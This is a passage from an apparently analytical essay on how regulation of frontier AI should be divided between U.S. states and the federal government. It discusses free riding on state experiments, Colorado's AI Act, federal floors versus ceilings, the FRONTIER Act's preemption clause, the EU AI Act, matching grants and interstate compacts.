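Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, raised the more basic problem that politicians who want to be reelected may experiment too little. A politician who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails, while politicians elsewhere can wait and copy it if it works.

States can have a strong incentive to wait for others to experiment. Suppose that a new kind of AI law has a 50 percent chance of success, that a success is worth $100 million to any state that adopts it, and that trying it costs $40 million. A state on its own would try it, because the expected benefit is $50 million. If an identical neighbor is already trying a version, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success from 50 to 75 percent. That increase is worth only $25 million to the state, so it waits, even though the second attempt would be worth $50 million to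 the two states together, more than it costs.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this problem and, unlike earlier work, lets each state choose which policy to test as well as whether to test one. States with different policy preferences free ride less because a neighbor's success is less useful to them.

Ideally, each state would test a policy close enough to its neighbor's preferences that the neighbor could use the result. In the model, states instead pick policies that the neighbor will dislike, so that the neighbor has to run its own experiment. They may even move away from their own preferred policy to do this. The effect is strongest between similar states, which would otherwise be the most tempted to wait for each other's results. The country then gets more experiments, but other states learn less from each one.

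Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let states experiment first and have the central government impose one policy on all of them later. Each state then competes to have its own policy chosen, which can make it more willing to experiment and more careful to design something other states can accept. The drawback is that some states must later give up a policy that suited them better. Stanford's business school, where Callander teaches, gives the example of health insurance, where the federal government eventually adopted elements of the Massachusetts reform enacted under Governor Mitt Romney (Stanford GSB, 2015).

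The frontier AI statutes only partly fit these theories. Forty-seven states have not passed one, as the theory of free riding predicts, but by waiting they gain some safety as well as information, because California's law already makes developers do things that protect people elsewhere. And the three statutes are very similar, whereas states trying to discourage free riding would be expected to choose different approaches.

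Competition to write the eventual federal law would better explain the similarity among state laws. A legislator who hopes Congress will copy a state's law has a reason to keep it moderate and familiar. But a simpler explanation is that state legislators worked together on their bills. The prospect of federal adoption would encourage states to experiment only if Congress were likely to adopt a successful state law. A moratorium that overrode state laws without replacing them would offer states no reward for a good experiment.

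Under Strumpf's model, either the states or the federal government could experiment more with AI policy. He finds that a central government will experiment more than states do when a policy that works in one place is very likely to work in the others, because that is when states free ride most on each other's experiments. Rules for frontier developers are an extreme case of this, since every state is regulating the same few companies. But states may experiment more if there are several promising policies to try, because each learns more from testing something new than from repeating its neighbor's test. For AI, the candidates include audits, incident reports, liability and licensing.

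He also assumes that the central government must use the same policy everywhere, but Cai and Treisman observe that it can try different policies in different regions. Wiseman and Owen, two law professors, looked at experiments in agriculture, natural resources, education and welfare, and found that federal agencies had designed and largely run the rigorous ones. A federal regulator could not vary frontier models by state, but it could audit some developers before others and compare the results. There are so few developers, however, that the comparison would be weak evidence.

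### What an experiment needs

A policy experiment is most informative when its effects stay where the policy applies, other places have different policies, and someone can observe the results.

The effects of state frontier safety laws are poorly contained within the state that passes them. If a developer follows California's rule for its whole business, people in Ohio bear some of the cost and share the benefit. Brandeis's promise that a state can experiment without risk to the others therefore does not hold. Ohio also cannot serve as a comparison group, since the same model is available there with the same safeguards. Researchers could compare developers before and after a law took effect, but the technology changes so fast that they could not easily separate the law's effect from that of other changes.

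The laws vary somewhat, mainly in their reporting deadlines and in Illinois's audit requirement. But when a duty covers the whole company, developers follow the strictest version, so their behavior doesn't vary by state. An auditor hired because of Illinois's law will examine the same safety framework that Californians rely on.

The greatest difficulty is judging a law by its results, because a law could prevent a catastrophe and leave almost no evidence that it had done so. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a law and half that with one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. Someone who initially thought the law was equally likely to halve the risk or have no effect, and then saw ten years without a catastrophe, should raise the probability that it halved the risk from 50 percent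 to only about 51 percent. Even a century without a catastrophe would raise it to only about 62 percent.

Less serious incidents are more common, so they provide more data, but the numbers are easy to misread. A rise in reports could mean that models have become more dangerous or that developers have become better at noticing problems. A state with a strict reporting law might look worse than one where companies report nothing.

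States can learn more about how their laws work as procedures. A developer may report an incident to New York after three days and send California a fuller report on it after two weeks. Officials could compare such pairs of reports to see how often the early one was wrong or left out something important. Because both reports would describe the same event, the comparison would be better than those in most policy experiments. However, the states would have to share the reports, and a developer could prevent the comparison by sending both states the same document on the third day.

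Until Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, developers will mostly be describing their own compliance. Afterward, anyone will be able to compare the published audit reports with those earlier descriptions and see whether the auditors found failures that the companies had not disclosed. Several years without such findings could mean that developers were complying or that the auditors were not looking hard enough. The reports would still help other states decide whether to copy the requirement, at no cost to themselves.

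Legislators can also compare how states draft their laws and avoid definitions that have caused disputes elsewhere. For instance, the argument over whether OpenAI broke its own framework depended partly on ambiguous wording in that framework. Another state could require clearer commitments without waiting to find out whether California's law had prevented a catastrophe.

### Colorado changes its mind

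Colorado's AI Act is the clearest example so far of a state reversing course. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notices.

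Supporters of state authority can point out that Colorado corrected its mistake within two years, and that a similar mistake in a federal law would have affected the whole country and might have lasted much longer. Other states also had time to watch what happened in Colorado. Virginia's legislature passed a comparable bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

But the original act never took effect, so Colorado learned nothing about whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost. Legislators were responding to predictions, complaints from businesses and the difficulty of putting the law into practice. They also faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. It is hard to tell from outside whether Colorado gave up a good law under pressure or recognized a bad one.

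This was a considerable missed opportunity because a law on hiring suits a state experiment far better than a law on training frontier models. The hiring law would have affected mainly people applying for jobs in Colorado, and employers make enough decisions in a year to produce useful data. Researchers could have compared hiring there with hiring in Utah or Kansas if Colorado had left the law in force long enough for them to collect the results.

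## Dividing the task between Washington and the states

Congress can share the regulation of frontier AI with the states by setting minimum standards that states may exceed, taking over some subjects and leaving the rest to the states, paying states to do more, or letting them reach agreements with each other. Each arrangement corrects only some errors.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor corrects under-regulation, because developers must meet it even if no state would have required as much. It does not prevent cost exporting, since a state can still set requirements as far above the floor as it likes. A federal ceiling stops cost exporting, but also stops states from making up for a federal rule that is too weak.

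In the example with two shares, the best rule was 10 units strict and brought the country a net gain of $500 million. The table shows the country's net gain if Congress enacts a rule half as strict and developers apply the strictest rule in force anywhere to their whole business.

| Strictest state rule | No federal rule | Federal floor of 5 units | Federal ceiling of 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | $180 million | $375 million | $375 million |
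| 8 units | $480 million | $480 million | $375 million |
| 16 units | $320 million | $320 million | $375 million |
| 25 units | −$625 million | −$625 million | $375 million |

The floor does better than the ceiling whenever the strictest state would choose a rule between 5 and 15 units. That range shrinks as Congress gets closer to the best rule of 10 units, and if Congress chose exactly 10, a ceiling would be ideal. Neither form corrects a federal rule that is too strict. If Congress chose 16 units, developers would have to meet all 16 whether or not states could add more.

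Congress could also set a floor of 5 units and a ceiling of 15. The country would then lose at most a quarter of the attainable gain. Congress needs only a rough idea of the best rule to set both limits, whereas a ceiling alone works well only if Congress sets it at nearly the right level.

Congress can also treat each duty separately. It could set a single form and deadline for incident reports that states could not change, which would spare developers duplicate work with little loss of safety. For audits, it could set only a minimum standard, so that Illinois could keep requiring more.

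Federal law allows only two standards for car exhaust, the federal one and California's, which other states may adopt only as an exact copy. If Congress gave California the same role for frontier AI, there would be less danger of California shifting the costs of its rules to other states than there was with cars, because most of the developers are in California, while most of the car factories were elsewhere. California might instead choose a rule barely stricter than the federal one.

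### When a strict state only moves the pollution

Cars also show how a federal rule can cancel out what strict states achieve. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) studies a plan by California and 13 other states to limit greenhouse gases per mile from new cars. A separate federal standard limited the average fuel use of the cars each company sold nationwide.

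Suppose a company sells 40 percent of its cars in the strict states, and the federal standard amounts to an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. If the strict states require 240 grams, the company can let its cars elsewhere average 340 and still meet the federal standard. The stricter rule then allows the company to sell more large cars in the other states, so overall emissions don't fall.

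Some companies would not use this room, because a company that already beats the federal average could have sold cars that use more fuel anyway. In the economists' simulation, higher emissions elsewhere offset 70 to 80 percent of the reduction from new cars in the strict states. The simulation also included older cars, which people keep longer when new ones become more expensive. The plan never took effect in this form, because in 2009 the federal government agreed to adopt national limits close to the states' own.

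A federal AI rule avoids this problem if every model has to meet it. Illinois could then demand more without allowing developers to do less in Ohio. The problem would return if Congress regulated an average. Suppose federal law let a developer's models help with dangerous requests in 1 percent of cases nationwide, and California allowed only 0.1 percent. A developer that could filter answers by location could let the rate elsewhere rise to about 1.1 percent. Tradable permits for training models would have the same defect, because a developer whose permit became useless under a strict state's rules could sell it to another developer.

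Enforcement could shift in a similar way even under a well-written floor. If a federal agency with a fixed staff spent less time on companies that Illinois already audited, it could spend more time checking others. That might be a sensible use of federal inspectors, but part of Illinois's spending on audits would in effect pay for checks on other companies.

### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they based their case for it partly on spillovers, writing that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines".

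The draft combined a federal ceiling on state regulation with a division of responsibilities by function. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept laws on what happens after a model is deployed and laws that apply to every industry. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these duties and the preemption would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

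One precedent for this kind of split is the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal agency control over wholesale electricity sales between states and left sales to households to the states (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). The economics favors a similar division for AI because rules on building a model have much larger spillovers than rules on using it.

But Congress drew the line between federal and state authority over electricity about fifty years after homes first had it. Bullock argues that nobody could have drawn that line well in the first decade. He adds that Congress has usually displaced state laws on a new technology only in narrow, well-understood areas, after deciding on its own policy. He would match the scope of preemption to that of the federal rules that replace state law.

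The June draft failed that test because it would have displaced state laws on some subjects without setting binding federal requirements in their place. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, among the laws the draft would displace. The office objected that the statute covers startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. It also listed part of a law on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video, for which the draft offered only voluntary federal standards.

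Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticized its preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Bullock thinks frontier development should ideally be a federal matter and judged the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but he concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

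The expiry date would have protected against a federal mistake, because Congress would have had to act to keep the ceiling in place. Whether three years is short enough depends on how fast the danger changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said at the December panel that Keith covered.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The bill would displace much less state law than the draft, but it would do so permanently.

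Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier statutes as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not seem to exempt duties that already exist.

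The bill would replace most of the state rules it displaced. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The largest would also have to give a federally licensed organization continuing access to check whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This definition would cover a company that spends heavily on training but sells little, which the states' threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue can miss. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

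The bill also separates rule-writing from enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would help if a federal administration lost interest in enforcing the law. It would also preserve some of the incentive for states to impose costs on one another, since an attorney general in a state without developers could gain publicity from a lawsuit whose cost fell in California. But they would all enforce the same federal rules, and no state could make those rules stricter.

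Some groups that had criticized the draft supported the new bill. According to a press release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases, they included Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Section 9 probably does not affect California's whistleblower protections, because it covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

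The ceiling could still lock in errors. The licensed organizations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is easier to pass than the economist's test, which requires every safeguard that reduces expected harm by more than it costs. Suppose a model offers $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in expected harm, and a $100 million safeguard would halve the harm. The model passes without the safeguard, although adding it would produce a net gain of $1.9 billion. Section 9(b) would stop a state from sending in auditors to apply a stricter test.

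A second danger is that the bill's preemption of state rules could outlast the federal duties it creates. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that nothing ties the two together, so if a court struck down the disclosure rules, the ban on state rules would still apply.

The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have six months to write the minimum requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned in June about displacing state laws before methods for evaluating models exist. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

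### A duty on both sides of the line

Section 9 lets states regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's "development, training, evaluation, or release". Many possible laws would fall near the line between regulating use and imposing such obligations.

Suppose Illinois barred electric utilities from running an AI agent unless its developer had published an outside test of whether criminals could use it to attack the power grid. The law would bind only the utilities, so a developer could ignore it and lose some customers in Illinois. But if those customers mattered enough, the developer would commission and publish the test, even though section 9(b) says Illinois cannot require it to.

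The Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). Federal law prevented local governments from setting emission standards for new vehicles, so an agency in the Los Angeles area told operators of buses and garbage trucks to buy cleaner ones. The Court refused to treat a rule for buyers as fundamentally different from a rule for manufacturers. Illinois could still lose, but it would have a somewhat better argument because section 9(b) applies to obligations on developers, whereas the car law applied to standards.

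The line also depends on the kind of company. A state could require a business that only uses other companies' models to report when a chatbot helps a customer plan an attack, but it could not require the same report from OpenAI about ChatGPT, because OpenAI developed the model. The developer would have the best information, but it would have to report serious incidents to Washington, not to the state.

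Section 9 is also broader than the federal duties on incident reports. It refers to incidents involving "an AI model" and sets no minimum size for a developer, so a state apparently could not require reports from a company too small to fall under the federal reporting rule.

In another respect, section 9(b) does not reach far enough, because its three areas leave out direct requirements on how to build a model. On its face, it would stop California from requiring a published safety plan but not from requiring developers to build in a shutdown switch, as SB 1047 would have done. On economic grounds, the opposite priority seems better, since requirements on the model itself are the hardest to confine to one state and can impose the most cost on other states. A court might decide that such a law conflicts with the purpose of the federal act, but the text does not expressly block the state rules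 that developers fear most.

### A floor after the elections

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into a floor. The federal act would then preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Rules on developing AI models | Disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Rules less protective than the federal act |
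| Time limit | Three years | None | Not settled, as bill text is unpublished |
| Could Illinois require stricter audits? | No | No | Yes |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1 and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he is drafting a testing and audit bill with its own floor. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn's March draft would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Most stricter state rules would therefore remain in force.

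None of this is close to becoming law. H.R. 9925 was still before House committees in the latest available record, and like every pending bill it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a floor. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

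They also disagreed about what a federal law should do. Matt Schruers, who speaks for CCIA's technology companies, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to settle any direct conflicts.

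Butler's proposal might give Schruers much of what he wants. If the federal rule were as strict as the strictest state's, few states would have a reason to add to it. But Congress would risk copying the strictest rule without asking whether it was worth the cost, and because the federal rule would be a floor, no state could relax it.

A floor also needs a way to decide which of two rules is more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since a report due in 48 hours protects people at least as well as one due in 72. It is harder to compare a state law that requires two shallow audits a year with a federal law that requires a single deep one. Under federal medical privacy rules, which let stricter state laws stand, the comparison is made provision by provision. The same approach to frontier AI would let states keep their strictest requirements, but a developer might have to follow the federal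 act together with parts of several state laws.

That drawback is small when state statutes are as mild and similar as the current three. A federal minimum standard with a limit on expensive state requirements for training would fit the evidence better than section 9(b), which does almost the reverse.

### How Europe divides the work

The European Union's AI Act sets the same requirements in every member country but divides supervision between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

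This resembles the split between building and using, but member countries have much less freedom than American states would have under section 9. The act is close to a ceiling for uses as well as for models. A few exceptions let countries adopt stricter rules, for instance to protect workers or to restrict police use of face recognition in public places. A country that wanted stricter rules on AI in hiring for reasons other than protecting workers would have little room to adopt them, although the effects would be largely local. Europe gives up more local choice than the economics of federalism supports, in return for a single market.

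Its treatment of general-purpose models is easier to defend. Under Europe's privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually takes the lead. Several of the largest American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, which critics have long accused of enforcing the law too slowly. Ireland gains jobs and taxes from these companies, while people across Europe bear the loss of privacy. Putting the Commission in charge of model providers removes that conflict of interest.

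When the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the act also lets the AI Office supervise the system. A complaint about ChatGPT could therefore go to the office that already oversees OpenAI's models. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same overlap between models and systems by limiting what states may require of developers, but it does not always ensure that another regulator acts in their place.

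### Paying states for what outsiders gain

Oates proposed correcting spillovers with matching grants, in which the central government covers a fixed fraction of each dollar that a state spends on a service. The fraction should equal the share of the benefit that goes to outsiders. If California bore the whole cost of a rule and received 12 percent of its benefit, Washington would pay 88 cents of each dollar. California would then compare 12 percent of the benefit with 12 percent of the cost and choose the rule that was best for the country. A lump sum would not work, because it would not lower the state's cost of making the rule stricter.

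When a rule also imposes costs on other states, the grant must instead reduce the state's share of the nationwide cost until it equals the state's share of the benefit. In the example with two shares, the state that hosts most developers receives 12 percent of the benefit and bears 60 percent of the cost. A grant covering 48 percent of the nationwide cost would lead it to choose 10 units instead of 2. The grant would then total $240 million, and the state's net gain would rise from $12 million to $60 million, ignoring the federal taxes its residents pay toward the grant.

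The state with 4 percent of the benefit and 1 percent of the cost needs the opposite treatment. Washington would have to charge it 3 percent of the nationwide cost, or $15 million at 10 units. The state would then stop at 10 units instead of 40.

Economic theory can justify a financial penalty for some state rules, but the penalty in President Trump's executive order of December 2025 is very different. The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over once they have paid for new networks. The failed moratorium of 2025 relied on the same broadband program. The penalty depends on whether federal officials consider a law burdensome, and they do not have to weigh its value to people in other states. California could therefore lose money for a rule that, under the theory, Washington should subsidize.

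The size of the penalty is also unrelated to spillovers. In 2023 the federal government divided the broadband money largely according to how many homes and businesses in each state lacked a good connection. California was allocated about $1.9 billion, Illinois about $1.0 billion and New York about $0.7 billion. Each could lose far less than that under the order, but the amount at risk still depends on the state's rural internet service. And because a state either qualifies for the money or doesn't, the penalty gives a state that has already lost it no further reason to moderate its law.

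A well-designed grant would depend on the two shares, which nobody can measure for an AI rule. Oates himself noted that federal matching rates often exceeded any plausible spillover, and that many grants were capped, so a state got nothing extra for doing more once it reached the cap. Most of the cost of an AI statute also falls on companies rather than state budgets. Washington could more easily pay for things that states do themselves, such as hiring people to read incident reports, or reimburse part of the cost of audits whose results everyone can use.

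### Agreements between states

States could also try to deal with spillovers without Washington. If the state that hosts most developers raised its rule from 2 units to 10, its residents would lose $192 million, while everyone else would gain $512 million. The other 49 states could cover that loss by paying an average of about $4 million each, in return for an average gain of more than $10 million.

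Each of those states would do better still if the others paid. Ohio benefits from a safer model whether or not it contributes, and the deal would probably survive without its $4 million. If enough states reasoned this way, there would be no deal. The host state might also exaggerate how much a stricter rule would hurt it, or pass a weak law first, hoping to be paid to improve it.

Requiring every state to sign would prevent free riding but create holdouts. A state whose signature is essential can demand much more than it loses by agreeing. For example, negotiators for seven states signed the Colorado River Compact, which divided the river's water, in 1922, but Arizona's legislature refused to ratify it until 1944. Congress had to let the agreement take effect with six states. The Constitution also requires congressional consent for agreements that would increase the states' power at the expense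 of the federal government, so an ambitious AI compact might still need Washington's approval.

A smaller group of states is easier to bring together but leaves out more of the people who benefit from regulation. Even if California, New York and Illinois each gave benefits to the others' residents the same weight as benefits to their own, they would still ignore most of the national benefit. Members are also free to leave. New Jersey left the northeastern states' agreement on power plant emissions after 2011 and rejoined in 2020.

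Agreements work better when nobody has to give up much. Fiefia and a Vermont Democrat, Monique Priestley, lead a task force of state legislators on AI policy, and he has said that worry about a patchwork is "why we're coming together". Such a group can agree on common definitions because every state gains from fewer disputes over them. The three states with frontier laws could also agree to accept a single incident report, sent to all of them within 72 hours. That would remove the most obvious duplication without an act of Congress, although California would first have to drop its 15-day deadline.
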